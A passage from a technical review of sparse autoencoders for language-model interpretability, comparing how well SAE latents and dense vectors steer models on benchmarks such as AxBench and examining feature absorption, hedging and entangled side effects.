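If the smallest dictionary contains the L latent but not the lion latent, a hole in the L latent increases that dictionary's squared error. On "lion", the error is 2 if the L latent doesn't fire and 1 if it does. The lion latent can't reduce this error, because it belongs to a larger dictionary.

Bussmann and colleagues compared this design on Gemma 2 2B with BatchTopK, a version of TopK that fixes the average number of active latents instead of the number for each token. With 40 active latents per token, the results were:

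| | BatchTopK SAE | Matryoshka SAE |
|---|---|---|
| Absorption rate | 0.49 | 0.05 |
| Latents needed per first letter | 3 | 1 |
| Variance explained | 72% | 70% |

The Matryoshka SAEs took about 50% longer to train, but they did better on tests of whether removing the latents for one concept left classifiers for other concepts intact. Unlike most other types, they generally did not get worse as the dictionary grew.

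But the small inner dictionaries are narrow SAEs, so they are prone to hedging. For example, the L latent can further reduce its error on "lion" by tilting towards w_lion. Absorption adds a negative amount of the specific feature to the general latent's encoder, while hedging adds a positive amount, so Chanin and colleagues proposed giving the inner dictionaries less weight to make the two effects roughly cancel. In a toy model, a weight of 0.25 produced nearly perfect latents. On Gemma 2 2B, giving each dictionary about 0.75 times the weight of the next larger one improved several scores, but no single weight suits every feature. *Attribution-Guided Distillation of Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) notes that nesting also doesn't guarantee the same features across training runs or levels of sparsity.

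### When theory guarantees recovery

Several theorems give conditions under which an SAE can recover the true features. *On the Limits of Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) proves that an SAE can do this when it has enough latents, no two feature directions have a positive dot product, and features are so rare that almost no activation contains more than one. The triangle of formality, refusal and past tense meets the condition on directions, since every dot product is −½. But features that form a hierarchy don't meet the condition on rarity, because "lion" always involves at least two features, however rare lions are.

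*Taming Polysemanticity in LLMs* (2025) allows several features at once, up to a fixed limit, and doesn't require knowing the total number of features. Its theorem also requires at least as many examples as there are features, which is easy to satisfy with billions of tokens of text.

Even if the features are recoverable in principle, an ordinary SAE may be unable to recover them. According to *Toward Identifiable Sparse Autoencoders* (2026), the guarantees of classical sparse coding require a dictionary whose directions don't overlap too much, and researchers have little idea whether SAEs learn such dictionaries. A textbook result shows how demanding the requirement can be. If μ is the largest absolute cosine between any two directions, a description is certain to be the sparsest one when it uses fewer than

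½(1 + 1/μ)

directions. With μ = 0.1 that allows five, whereas SAEs typically use dozens per token. This is a worst-case limit, and recovery often works well beyond it, but without a guarantee. The same paper argues that the usual encoder, a single matrix followed by a cut-off, is probably too simple to find the sparsest description even when the dictionary is correct.

### Comparisons with random dictionaries

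*Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues, 2026) tested how well SAEs recover features from artificial data with known features. The data had 3,200 random feature directions in 100 dimensions, with about 20 active at a time, and each SAE was given the correct number of latents and the correct sparsity. When all features were equally common, a TopK SAE recovered 99.9% of them. Three other designs, including Matryoshka, recovered almost none, though they explained about two-thirds of the variance. When some features were much rarer than others, as in real text, TopK recovered 43% and the other three recovered 7–9%, and all four found mainly the most common features.

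These results seem to conflict with Paulo and Belrose's finding that TopK SAEs are the less stable type on real activations. The artificial features occurred independently, so the data contained no hierarchies. An SAE that does well on such data may still fail on a real model.

Korznikov and colleagues then trained SAEs on Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3 8B, keeping parts of each SAE fixed at random values. In the most successful version, each decoder direction had to keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its random starting point. The table compares this version with fully trained SAEs.

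| | Nearly fixed directions | Fully trained |
|---|---|---|
| Variance explained | 0.79 | 0.85 |
| Interpretability of latents | 0.87 | 0.90 |
| Finding a concept with one latent | 0.69 | 0.72 |
| Editing one fact and keeping others | 0.73 | 0.72 |

Heap and colleagues (2026) similarly conclude in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* that high interpretability scores don't show that an SAE has recovered features the model computes with. Korznikov and colleagues describe their own results as a criticism of the tests rather than a rejection of SAEs.

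Training could still change the nearly fixed directions substantially, because a cosine of 0.8 leaves 36% of a direction's squared length free to change. When the directions were completely fixed at random values, the editing score fell to between 0.57 and 0.62. That score averages success at changing the target fact with success at preserving other facts, so an edit that did nothing would score about 0.5. Completely random directions therefore did better than no edit, but much worse than learned ones.

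In the editing test, an edit might move Paris to Japan while keeping French as its language. Researchers use labelled examples to train a mask that selects which latents to copy from another city, such as Tokyo. The nearly fixed dictionary did as well as the fully trained one, so selective edits may depend more on choosing a good combination of latents than on having the model's true features. This supports the view that entangled features are good enough for control when someone can measure the results.

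### What the faults do to steering

In the example of "lamp" and "lion", the L latent has a strength of 1 on "lamp" and 0 on "lion", although both activations contain one unit of the L direction. Clamping therefore affects the two words differently:

| Intervention | "lamp" | "lion" |
|---|---|---|
| Clamp the L latent to 0 | L removed | No change |
| Clamp the L latent to 3 | L rises from 1 to 3 | L rises from 1 to 4 |
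| Clamp the lion latent to 0 | No change | Both L and lion removed |

Switching off the L latent misses "lion", and switching off the lion latent also affects spelling. Similarly, switching off a general deception latent could miss the forms of deception that have their own latents.

Adding a fixed amount of the L direction works equally well on both words, because it doesn't depend on when the latent fires. Removal can also work if a developer ignores the encoder and subtracts (h · w_L)w_L, which removes the L direction wherever it came from. In a real model, this would also remove part of every other feature that overlaps with L. Absorption is therefore mainly a problem for people who use the latent to detect when a concept is present.

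When a concept is split across several latents, someone has to find them all. Most methods, like that of Zhao and colleagues, keep the latents that behave most differently on examples with and without the concept. Liu, Wang and Zou (2026) show in *Enhancing SAE-based Steering via Neighbor Integrated Feature Selection* that this often misses useful latents. They kept the top 50 latents and drew another 50 at random from those ranked 51 to 150. Some of the 32 sets they made this way steered Gemma 2 2B better than the original top 100.

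Liu and colleagues' method starts from the highest-scoring latents and adds the nearest neighbours of each, measured by the cosine between decoder directions, with less weight for less similar neighbours. They added this step to four existing selection methods and tested each on three tasks: changing sentiment, reducing toxicity, and resolving conflicts between the prompt and what the model had learned. On Llama 2 7B and Gemma 2 2B, success rates rose in all 24 comparisons, but by only 1.4 percentage points on average and by less than 2 points in 19 of them. Features split across several latents seem to explain only a small part of the failures, unless similarity between directions is a poor way to find the pieces. Liu and colleagues checked the fluency of the text but not whether the extra latents changed other behaviours.

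In *Look Before You Steer* (Khan, Channawar and colleagues, 2026), latents whose decoder directions had many close neighbours also tended to need less steering. The paper took latents that were more active on safety-related prompts and recorded the smallest steering strength that raised a model's refusal rate by 10 percentage points. In the clearest case, a middle layer of Gemma 2 9B, the rank correlation between crowding and the required strength was −0.55. It was between −0.16 and −0.27 on Llama 3.1 8B, and it weakened or disappeared in the deepest layers tested. Crowding helped to rank the latents by required strength but barely predicted the actual strength each one needed.

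Khan and colleagues' explanation is that steering along one direction also pushes any neighbouring directions that overlap with it. When those neighbours also promote refusal, as the pieces of a split concept might, a small push is enough to cause refusal. But the same overlap would also push neighbours that do something else, so a latent that needs only a small push could also be less selective. Khan and colleagues left measuring side effects to future work.

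## Whether sparse steering works better than dense steering

In the best-known comparison, AxBench (Wu et al., January 2025), steering with difference-in-means vectors, which are dense and not disentangled, worked better than steering with an SAE's latents, and an ordinary prompt worked better than both. If reliable control depended on disentangled features, we might expect latents to beat dense vectors. Researchers have since raised the scores for latents considerably, but new training methods have raised the scores for dense vectors by more.

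### How AxBench scores steering

AxBench covers two layers each of Gemma 2 2B and Gemma 2 9B, with 500 concepts per layer. Wu and colleagues took the concepts from a language model's descriptions of Gemma Scope latents, so each concept has a latent that supposedly represents it. For methods that need examples, GPT-4o-mini wrote responses that contain the concept.

To test a steering method, they give the steered model ten instructions per concept. A language model rates every answer 0, 1 or 2 for how well it includes the concept (C), how relevant it is to the instruction (I) and how fluent it is (F). The score is the harmonic mean of the three ratings:

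S = 3 / (1/C + 1/I + 1/F)

If any rating is zero, the score is zero. A fluent answer all about the Golden Gate Bridge that ignores the question gets 0, although its ordinary average would be 1.33. An answer that mentions the bridge awkwardly but is otherwise perfect gets 1.5. An average score of 0.165 could therefore mean that 11% of answers score 1.5 and the rest score 0. Five of the ten instructions determine the best steering strength for each concept, and the other five determine the final score.

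The relevance and fluency ratings detect some of the damage steering does. But like the tests of Mancelle-3B, the score doesn't show whether steering one concept also changes another.

The table gives averages over the four layers. Detection is the probability that a method ranks a text with the concept above one without it, so random guessing scores 0.5.

| Method | How it works | Detection | Steering |
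|---|---|---|---|
| Prompting | Asks for the concept | 0.929 | 0.894 |
| LoReFT | Trains small changes to activations | – | 0.741 |
| LoRA | Trains small changes to weights | – | 0.615 |
| ReFT-r1 | Trains one direction to detect and steer | 0.938 | 0.543 |
| Difference in means | Subtracts average activations | 0.942 | 0.239 |
| SAE | Uses the latent with the matching description | 0.695 | 0.165 |
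| SAE-A | Uses the latent that best detects the concept in labelled examples | 0.917 | 0.157 |
| Linear probe | Trains one direction to detect | 0.940 | 0.098 |

Dense methods scored both above and below the sparse SAE. ReFT-r1, difference in means and the linear probe all produce a single dense vector from the same labelled examples, yet their scores range from 0.098 to 0.543. Difference in means led the SAE by more in the earlier layer of the smaller model (0.297 to 0.177) than in the later layer of the larger model (0.158 to 0.140). Across concepts, its win rate against the SAE was 58.7%, with ties counted as half a win.

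Wu and colleagues say the SAE scored low partly because its latents are poorly described. The descriptions are often about particular words and miss more abstract concepts. If a latent's description is wrong, steering with that latent can work perfectly and still score zero.

### Latents that detect and latents that produce

Better descriptions of latents would not be enough to make them steer well. SAE-A, which chooses latents using labelled examples, raised detection from 0.695 to 0.917 but steered slightly worse. The linear probe is an even clearer example because it detects concepts almost as well as any method but steers worse than a latent.

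*SAEs Are Good for Steering* (Arad, Mueller and Belinkov, 2025) explains this by distinguishing latents that respond to a concept in the text from latents that make the model write about it. Steering uses only a latent's decoder direction, so steering with a latent that fires reliably on the word "primary" may not make the model any more likely to write that word.

To tell the two kinds apart, they multiply a latent's direction by the matrix that turns the model's final activations into token scores. The twenty highest-scoring tokens are the ones the latent would promote if nothing happened in between. They then compute two scores:

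1. The input score is the share of the tokens that most strongly activate the latent that are among those twenty.
2. The output score is the increase in the probability of the likeliest of the twenty, adjusted for its rank, when the latent is turned up strongly and the model continues the phrase "In my experience,".

In Gemma 2, latents with high input scores are mostly in the first half of the model, and latents with high output scores are mostly in the last third. Few latents score highly on both. One latent in layer 8 fires on "primary" and has an input score of 0.82 but an output score near zero. Moderate steering with it had no recognisable effect, and strong steering made the model repeat "school". A latent for hair in layer 22 has an output score of 0.81, and steering with it at the right strength made the model write a sensible sentence about a girl whose hair was a mess.

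Arad and colleagues then repeated the AxBench test on Gemma 2 9B, removing latents with low output scores:

| | Layer 20 | Layer 31 |
|---|---|---|
| SAE score reported by Wu and colleagues | 0.191 | 0.140 |
| Repeated test, all latents | 0.293 | 0.387 |
| Output score of at least 0.01 | 0.338 | 0.454 |
| Output score of at least 0.1 | 0.546 | 0.470 |

They describe the improvement over the original scores as nearly threefold. But in layer 31, three-quarters of the improvement was there before they removed any latents, so that part must come from changes in the test. They used different instructions and a different judge, Claude 3.7 Sonnet. They also averaged the three ratings over a concept's five answers before taking the harmonic mean, whereas AxBench scores each answer separately. If one answer is rated 2, 0 and 2 for concept, relevance and fluency, and another is rated 0, 2 and 2, both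 get zero when scored separately. Averaging the ratings first gives 1, 1 and 2, for a score of 1.2. Averaging first can never lower the result, so we can't compare these scores with the published ones for other methods.

The fair comparison is between filtered and unfiltered latents. The strictest filter raised the average score by 86% in layer 20 and 21% in layer 31, a substantial gain for a test that takes one run of the model per latent. However, the filtered averages cover only the concepts whose latents survived, so a higher average doesn't help a developer who wants to control one of the other concepts. The output score is also based on particular words, so it may be less useful for behaviours such as sycophancy that have no characteristic vocabulary.

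### Matching latents to topics

Jørgensen and Hansen start from the latents rather than a list of concepts. They take posts from eleven Stack Exchange forums, on subjects from cooking to physics, where users tag each post by topic. For each latent, they compute the share of a post's tokens on which it is active and check how well a cut-off on that share predicts each tag. They ignore tags with few posts and latents with very low output scores, then keep the 50 best latent-tag pairs in each forum.

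When Gemma 2 9B was steered by clamping these latents and scored as in AxBench, its average on several forums was about as high as AxBench's score for LoRA, around 0.6. Prompting still scored higher.

Two of their checks suggest that the improvement is real. They ran 100 random latents with their original descriptions through the same test and got scores close to the original ones, so the test was no easier. The latents they had matched to tags also steered better than random ones when both kept their original descriptions, so the matching improves the choice of latents as well as their descriptions.

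The comparison with LoRA is much weaker, because the LoRA score comes from AxBench's concepts and nobody retrained LoRA on the tags. The tags are often simple topics such as baseball or China, while AxBench includes concepts such as programming code with syntax errors. Prompting also scored higher on the tags than on AxBench's concepts, so the tags are probably easier, and LoRA would probably have scored higher on them too. Keeping only the 50 best matches also leaves out every topic for which the SAE has no good latent, whereas LoRA was scored on every concept on its list.

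Jørgensen and Hansen also tuned the strength for each latent separately. They mistakenly say that AxBench used one strength for all of them, when Wu and colleagues chose the strength separately for every concept. Jørgensen and Hansen did tune more extensively, trying twenty strengths and choosing among them using fifteen instructions at a time instead of AxBench's five, which should make the choice more reliable.

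The reason labelled data helped here and not in SAE-A is less obvious. One reason may be that AxBench needed a latent for every concept, including concepts for which no latent steers well. Another may be that the two methods measure a latent's activity differently. SAE-A uses the latent's strongest activation in each text, which favours latents for individual words. The other method uses the share of tokens on which the latent is active, which favours latents that stay on throughout a discussion of a topic, and those may have more influence on what the model writes about.

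Jørgensen and Hansen could not steer well at all when they tried the method on Llama 3.1 8B with a different collection of SAEs. Some of AxBench's ratings are also questionable. When Jørgensen and Hansen amplified a latent for ornithology and asked about Walt Disney, the model described a plain, mousey bird that grew up among finches and sparrows, but the judge rated the concept as absent.

### Whether more interpretable SAEs steer better

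If disentanglement makes latents better for steering, SAEs with more interpretable latents should steer better. Wang, Hu and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Does Higher Interpretability Imply Better Utility?* with 90 SAEs, covering three models, five SAE designs and six levels of sparsity. They measured interpretability by having a language model describe a latent from examples and then use the description to predict which other texts activate it. They measured steering by applying AxBench's scoring to 100 latents from each SAE.

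Kendall's rank correlation between the SAEs' interpretability and their steering performance was 0.298, where 1 means that both measures put every pair of SAEs in the same order and −1 means that they put every pair in opposite orders. So if we pick two of the SAEs at random, the more interpretable one also steers better about 65% of the time, compared with 50% if the measures were unrelated.

Many of the sampled latents hardly affect the output, perhaps in some cases because more specific latents have absorbed part of their role. Wang and colleagues therefore looked for latents that change the model's confidence in its next token, in either direction, when turned up. Keeping only these raised the average steering score more than choosing by output score did:

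| | All latents | Chosen by output score | Chosen by change in confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | 0.133 | 0.233 | 0.328 |
| Qwen2.5 3B | 0.171 | 0.292 | 0.399 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 0.142 | 0.255 | 0.289 |

The 52.52% advantage over the output score that the paper reports is the difference between two percentage gains over unselected latents. Dividing one column of the table by the other instead gives advantages of 13% to 41%. These figures are probably somewhat too high, because Wang and colleagues tested several groups of latents for each SAE and kept the best.

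Among the selected latents, which have a strong effect, the correlation between an SAE's interpretability and how well it steers fell to 0.08, which is indistinguishable from zero. So the original correlation may have arisen partly because less interpretable SAEs contain more latents that do nothing.

This is evidence against using interpretability scores to choose an SAE for steering, but it is weaker evidence about disentanglement, because the scores measure disentanglement poorly. Korznikov and colleagues' SAEs with nearly fixed random directions scored almost as high as fully trained ones, and a latent that mixes correlated features (feature hedging) can still be easy to describe.

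The two studies' findings about sparsity are compatible, although Jørgensen and Hansen present theirs as a contrast with Wang and colleagues' earlier result. Wang and colleagues measured whether SAEs with more interpretable latents also steer better on average. The correlation was strongest, at 0.54, among SAEs with about 50 active latents per token. It fell to 0.18 at 160 and was slightly negative, though not clearly different from zero, at 520 and 820. Each of these correlations rests on only 15 SAEs, so the decline is uncertain. Jørgensen and Hansen tested a few latents they had carefully matched to tags, and found that these steered about equally well whether they came from sparser or less sparse SAEs. Both results can hold because a less sparse SAE can have many useless latents and still contain 50 good ones.

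### Better ways to find a dense vector

Difference in means is a simple way to compute a dense vector, and newer methods do far better. Heyman and Vandeputte (2026), in *Steer Like the LLM*, observe that a prompt also steers a model by changing its activations. They run the same response through the model with and without the steering prompt and compute the difference in activations. This difference is large at some tokens and close to zero at others, whereas ordinary steering adds the same vector at every token.

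They therefore learn a vector v and a rule for how strongly to apply it at each token:

h′ = h + α · ReLU(w · h + b) · v

Here the learned weights w and b determine the strength from the activation, and α sets the overall strength. One version is trained to make the steered activations match those under the prompt as closely as possible. Another is trained to make the response that contains the concept as likely as possible. Other versions are trained with the same strength at every token.

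Their results let us compare the effects of several choices that differ between dense and sparse methods. All scores in the next table are for layer 20 of Gemma 2 9B. The row for weak latents comes from the repeated test by Arad and colleagues, so only the change within that row is meaningful.

| What changes | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Latent chosen with labelled examples instead of by description | 0.191 | 0.186 |
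| Latents with weak effects on the output removed | 0.293 | 0.546 |
| Difference in means instead of a latent, both from the same examples | 0.186 | 0.322 |
| Dense vector trained to match the prompt's effect instead of difference in means | 0.322 | 0.903 |
| Strength set separately for each token | 0.903 | 0.900 |

Changing how a dense vector is trained makes by far the largest difference. Both versions of the vector add one direction at one layer with the same strength at every token, and neither involves disentangling anything. Supervision also matters, but only if the method can use it well. SAE-A can use labelled examples only to choose among existing latents, while the trained vector can take whatever direction works best.

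The details vary between models. On Gemma 2 2B, a vector trained to match the prompt's effect scored 0.311, while one trained to make the desired response likely scored 0.504, or 0.618 when its strength was set token by token. Implementation also matters. Wu and colleagues had trained a vector to make responses with the concept more likely, and it scored 0.024 in the 9B layer, while Heyman and Vandeputte got 0.633 with much the same objective. We may therefore learn little about density or sparsity by comparing a single dense method with a single sparse one.

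Steering at every layer, with strengths set token by token, scored 1.120 on Gemma 2 9B, where prompting scored 1.075, and 0.871 on Gemma 2 2B, where prompting scored 0.731. These scores contradict AxBench's original conclusion that steering is far behind prompting. On the 2B model, however, steering made the answers noticeably less relevant to the instruction. The prompting baseline seems stable, since *Towards Steering without Sacrifice* (2026) retested it on Gemma 2 9B and got 1.079.

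The original fine-tuning scores are also out of date. *On Potentiality and Actuality Of Foundation Models* (2026) reports 0.914 for LoRA on Gemma 2 2B, where Wu and colleagues reported about 0.64. Jørgensen and Hansen therefore probably matched a score with SAE latents that is well below what LoRA can achieve.

Latents still have a practical advantage, because a developer can try one without collecting examples or training anything. If the developer already has examples of the concept, a trained dense vector is the better choice based on current scores.

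### Comparisons with the same supervision

None of these results isolates the effect of disentanglement, because the dense and sparse methods also differ in other ways. *A Comparative Analysis of Sparse Autoencoder and Activation Difference* (Xie, 2025) comes closer by deriving both kinds of vector from the same pairs of prompts. For mathematics, one prompt in each pair contained worked examples and the other did not. The dense vector was the average difference in activations between the two prompts. The sparse vector was the direction of a single latent, chosen from those that were often among the most active with the examples but not without them.

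Constant steering with a latent made the model repeat one word, so Xie reduced the strength as the answer went on. The latent then scored higher than the dense vector on all four mathematics tests with Gemma 2 2B, and on three of the four with Gemma 2 9B. But both vectors acted mainly by changing how the answer began. With the dense vector, the larger model consistently started with "First", and adding that word to the prompt without any steering worked about as well. The latent had much the same effect as adding the word "to". The table gives the percentage of problems that Gemma 2 9B solved.

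| Test | No steering | Dense vector | Adding "First" | Latent | Adding "to" |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 22.3 | 53.4 | 53.9 | 49.1 | 48.7 |
| ASDiv | 72.7 | 70.5 | 69.0 | 73.6 | 73.5 |
| MAWPS | 80.2 | 79.7 | 79.2 | 82.1 | 81.6 |
| SVAMP | 64.7 | 54.5 | 55.6 | 68.6 | 67.5 |

The latent's wins are therefore weak evidence that sparse directions represent reasoning better. They may have occurred only because "to" is a better opening word than "First" for most of these problems.

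On formatting instructions, neither method was consistently better. The dense vector produced valid JSON in 97.6% of cases, compared with 43.9% for the best latent. For text in capital letters, the latent succeeded in 81.6% of cases and the dense vector in 65.5%. The dense vector was slightly better for lower case, and the two mostly performed about equally for answers in ten languages. The latent that worked for capital letters was described as being about rules and conditions in user agreements, so searching the descriptions for capitals would not have found it.

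### Changing only the representation

In *Sparse Autoencoders as a Steering Basis for Phase Synchronization*, Hu, Glatt and Liu (2026) ran one steering procedure on three representations of the same model. The model predicts how a fluid flows past a cylinder and is not a language model. Vortices form in a regular cycle behind the cylinder, and the predictions can gradually run ahead of the real flow or fall behind it. Steering is meant to shift the predicted cycle in time without changing anything else.

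The procedure looks for two features that oscillate at the same rate, a quarter of a cycle apart, like a cosine and a sine. If their values are a and b, it replaces them with

a′ = a cos φ − b sin φ, b′ = a sin φ + b cos φ

If a = cos θ and b = sin θ, the new values are cos(θ + φ) and sin(θ + φ), so the oscillation moves forward by φ and keeps its size. The procedure learns how φ should change over time to bring the flow as close as possible to the target.

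Hu and colleagues applied the method to an SAE's latents, to principal components (the directions of greatest variation) and to the model's raw activations. It removed 26.1% of the squared error with the SAE, 16.0% with principal components and 4.1% with raw activations. The researchers attribute the SAE's better result to disentanglement. The SAE's latents respond to separate regions of the flow, so rotating two of them disturbs little else, whereas every principal component combines all the coordinates of the activation.

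This is stronger evidence for disentanglement than anything in AxBench, because the supervision, intervention and tuning were the same throughout. Hu and colleagues chose the settings on the same simulation they used for the final test, but that can't explain the ranking, since even the worst of fifteen SAE settings removed 21.3% of the error. A more serious problem is that the SAE had 1,024 latents, while the raw activations had 128 coordinates. The SAE therefore offered many more pairs to choose from, and might have contained a better one even if it were no more disentangled. The experiment also covered only one type of flow and one time shift, and even with the SAE, the remaining error was about as large as a typical velocity.

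The usual ways of steering with latents failed on this model. Adding a constant to the chosen latents had no effect, multiplying them by a constant more than doubled the squared error, and clamping them made it almost six times as large. Clamping stops an oscillation instead of shifting it, however well the SAE has separated that oscillation from everything else. So disentangled latents were not enough for control; the intervention also had to suit the behaviour.

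*Steered Generation via Gradient-Based Optimization on Sparse Query Features* (2026) compares optimising sparse latents with optimising dense activations to steer a model towards each of the six levels of Bloom's taxonomy, which classifies learning tasks from remembering facts to creating something new. Under AxBench's scoring, the sparse version did best on five of the six. On "understand" it scored 0.950, compared with 0.907 for the dense version and 0.752 for a vector based on average differences. Most of the improvement over average differences on that level therefore came from optimising the intervention, and switching from dense activations to sparse latents added a little more. On "evaluate" the sparse version's lead was only 0.01.

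## Whether separate features have separate effects

AxBench and similar tests score one concept at a time, but Mueller and colleagues measured several concepts each time they steered a model. Steering with a latent that tracked only one concept usually changed others too, which they had not expected.

They generated sentences from a grammar with labelled choices, so they knew exactly which concepts each sentence contained. Every sentence has a voice (active or passive), a tense (present or past), a sentiment (positive, neutral or negative) and a domain (news, science, fantasy or other), for a total of eleven values. They trained several types of SAE on the activations of Pythia-70M and Gemma 2 2B for about 380,000 of these sentences. To see whether correlated data causes entanglement, they repeated some sentences so that science and positive sentiment occurred together more often, up to a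 correlation of 1.

### What each latent tracks

Mueller and colleagues trained classifiers to predict each concept from the latents, and recorded how much the classifiers relied on each latent. If pⱼ is the share of a latent's importance that concerns concept j, the latent's disentanglement score is

D = 1 + Σⱼ pⱼ log₄ pⱼ

A latent that helps to predict only tense scores 1. One equally useful for tense and voice scores ½, and one equally useful for all four concepts scores 0. The completeness score applies the same idea to a concept. It is 1 if only one latent helps to predict that concept, and falls towards 0 as more latents contribute.

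Unlike the model's raw activations, all the SAEs scored high on disentanglement, meaning that most latents carried information about one concept. They scored low on completeness because each concept was spread over many latents. For most types of SAE, a classifier needed about ten latents to reach the point where adding more helped little. For ReLU SAEs, the type that Templeton and colleagues used, even fifty were not enough.

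Correlated training data did less harm than one might expect. For some SAE types, latents still matched concepts at correlations of up to 0.5. For sparse shift autoencoders, they did so even at a correlation of 1, when every science sentence was positive. Mueller and colleagues say that the theory behind the method predicts this result, but Joshi and colleagues' theorem requires some pairs of texts in which one concept changes without the other.

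### What each latent changes

To steer a value such as past tense, Mueller and colleagues picked the latent whose activation correlated with it best and clamped that latent to five times its highest value in the training data. They then used linear probes on the model's final layer to estimate how the log-odds of every value had changed. (The log-odds are the logarithm of the probability that a value is present divided by the probability that it is absent.) If Δᵢⱼ is the change in value j when they steer the latent for value i, then

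selectivity of latent i = |Δᵢᵢ| / Σⱼ |Δᵢⱼ|

The sum covers only the values of the other three concepts, because making a sentence past tense is supposed to make it less present tense. A second score, independence, divides |Δᵢᵢ| by the changes that the other concepts' latents cause in value i.

The table gives the average selectivity when the correlation between science and positive sentiment was weak (0.1) or strong (0.9).

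| Type of SAE | Pythia, weak | Pythia, strong | Gemma, weak | Gemma, strong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU | 0.29 | 0.31 | 0.25 | 0.29 |
| TopK | 0.84 | 0.53 | 0.45 | 0.67 |
| Sparse shift | 0.29 | 0.50 | 0.37 | 0.36 |

These scores look worse than they are because the denominator adds up seven to nine unwanted changes. A latent that changed everything equally would score only 0.11 to 0.14. At a score of 0.25, the unwanted changes total four times the intended one, but each is on average about half as large as the intended one. At 0.84, each is on average about 15% as large. The sum also counts a shift from present to past tense twice, as a rise in past tense and a fall in present tense. Still, an unwanted change half as large as the intended one is a serious side effect. The best single latent, from a sparse shift autoencoder, changed its target 1.29 times as much as everything else combined,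 so selective latents exist for some concepts.

Identifiability theory didn't predict which SAEs would steer most selectively. TopK SAEs lack the identifiability guarantee that sparse shift autoencoders have, yet they were more selective in all four comparisons. The comparisons aren't entirely fair, because Mueller and colleagues trained the sparse shift autoencoders on the final layer and the others on the middle one. Correlated training data doesn't explain the entanglement, since selectivity was higher under the strong correlation in four of the six cases.

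A more likely reason is that the disentanglement score measures when a latent fires, and Arad and colleagues found that latents that detect a concept are often poor at producing it. Mueller and colleagues therefore repeated the experiment with latents chosen for their estimated effect on the probes. The resulting changes were larger but slightly less selective. A latent can strongly affect several things at once, so choosing latents that affect the output doesn't make them selective.

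The model may also have learned associations that no SAE could remove. The grammar combines science with every voice and sentiment, but scientific writing on the internet often uses the passive. Even if a latent represented only science, turning it up could still lead later layers to make passive sentences more likely.

Some of the measured entanglement may come from the method. Mueller and colleagues checked on ordinary activations that each probe responded only to its own concept, but the probes may be less accurate when a latent is clamped to five times its maximum. They printed only a few samples of generated text. In one, they steered Gemma towards science and it continued "Once upon a time" with a girl born with a heart condition. When they used an SAE trained on data in which science was always positive, the girl was also "brave".

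### Entangled effects that add up

Mueller and colleagues also steered two latents, a and b, at once. If the latents don't interact, the change in a concept should be the sum of the changes that each causes alone:

Δ(a and b) = Δ(a) + Δ(b)

The experiment paired each of two latents, for science and positive sentiment, with latents for unrelated concepts at five strengths. The sum of the paired latents' separate effects predicted their actual combined effect with an R² (the share of variation explained) between 0.98 and 1.00 in every case, even for SAEs trained on strongly correlated data.

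So effects can be entangled and still predictable. Someone who knows how much less positive the science latent makes sentences can predict what will happen when they add the sentiment latent. Known side effects can also be cancelled, as in the example of warmth and sycophancy, and one condition for this is that effects add up. This predictability is good evidence that control can work without selective latents, at least for measured concepts.

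The evidence is weaker than an R² of 1.00 suggests. Additivity is almost guaranteed for the sparse shift autoencoders, because steering and probing both happen at the final layer, and a linear probe's output for a sum of vectors is the sum of its outputs for each vector. Only the experiments with SAEs in the middle layer tested whether effects remain additive after passing through the layers between steering and probing.

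R² can also be high when the predictions are noticeably wrong, because the results at the strongest steering dominate it. Suppose the actual changes at the five strengths were 0.2, 1, 2, 4 and 10, and every prediction was off by 0.5. R² across all five would still be 0.98, although the prediction at the lowest strength was off by more than twice the actual change.

The test covered only pairs of latents, four concepts and short sentences from one grammar. Mueller and colleagues also didn't steer with any dense vectors for comparison. They used their probes, which are dense directions, only for detection and measurement, although the probes detected the concepts better than the latents did except when the correlation was very strong. The experiment therefore shows that disentangled latents don't guarantee selective steering, but not whether difference-in-means vectors would have been more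 or less selective.

### Latents for facts and latents for operations

The same latent may also do different things in different prompts. In *Sparse Autoencoders Encode Both Concepts and Functions*, Hoang, Chatterjee and colleagues (2026) removed one latent at a time from Gemma 2 2B, in up to 64 prompts per latent, and recorded how the score of every possible next token changed. If a latent always has the same effect, these changes should point in the same direction across prompts and differ only in size.

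They distinguish two kinds of latent, using names borrowed from programming. A value-like latent represents a fixed piece of information, such as the country a city is in. A pointer-like latent supports an operation on whatever the prompt contains, such as copying the word that followed an earlier phrase, which might be "apple" in one prompt and "car" in the next.

Hoang and colleagues classed latents as value-like if a trained mask selected them for changing a city's country while leaving the city's other attributes alone. They classed latents as pointer-like if they were active in at least 90% of a task's examples. The four tasks were copying from random words, matching words to labels given in the prompt, applying rules about made-up categories, and translating single words. Translation is a mixed case because it also needs stored vocabulary.

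The pointer-like latents affect the model's accuracy. When Hoang and colleagues removed the 20 they found in a Matryoshka SAE for the made-up rules, accuracy fell from 100% to 17.9%. Removing other latents with similar activity left accuracy at 92.1% on average.

The next table totals their results for three types of SAE. It leaves out value-like latents that were active in too few prompts to judge, and counts a pointer-like latent once for each task it appears in.

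| Pattern of effects across prompts | Pointer-like | Value-like |
|---|---|---|
| One shared direction | 3 (1.3%) | 25 (0.2%) |
| A few dimensions | 3 (1.3%) | 2,032 (19%) |
| Spread over many dimensions | 74 (31%) | 2,589 (24%) |
| Other patterns | 0 | 26 (0.2%) |
| No pattern fitted | 159 (67%) | 5,960 (56%) |

Hardly any latent of either kind had the same effect everywhere. The effects of value-like latents more often stayed within a few dimensions, so steering with one should give a limited range of results, though the result in a given prompt may still be hard to predict. For example, Hoang and colleagues suggest that removing a latent for France might favour another country in one prompt and another language in the next.

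The "value-like" label is doubtful for many of these latents. In the ReLU SAE, the mask selected 12,900 of about 65,000 latents, and a fifth of the dictionary can't all be about countries. The result for pointer-like latents follows partly from how Hoang and colleagues chose them. A latent that is active regardless of the answer and helps produce it must favour different tokens in different prompts.

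They conclude that a fixed vector may not be enough to control operations such as copying, and that the intervention may need to adapt to each prompt. But their own removal experiment suggests otherwise. Each latent has a fixed direction, and removing a few of those directions disrupted the task across thousands of prompts with different answers. The steering vector doesn't need to contain "apple" or "car" if later layers copy the word from the prompt.

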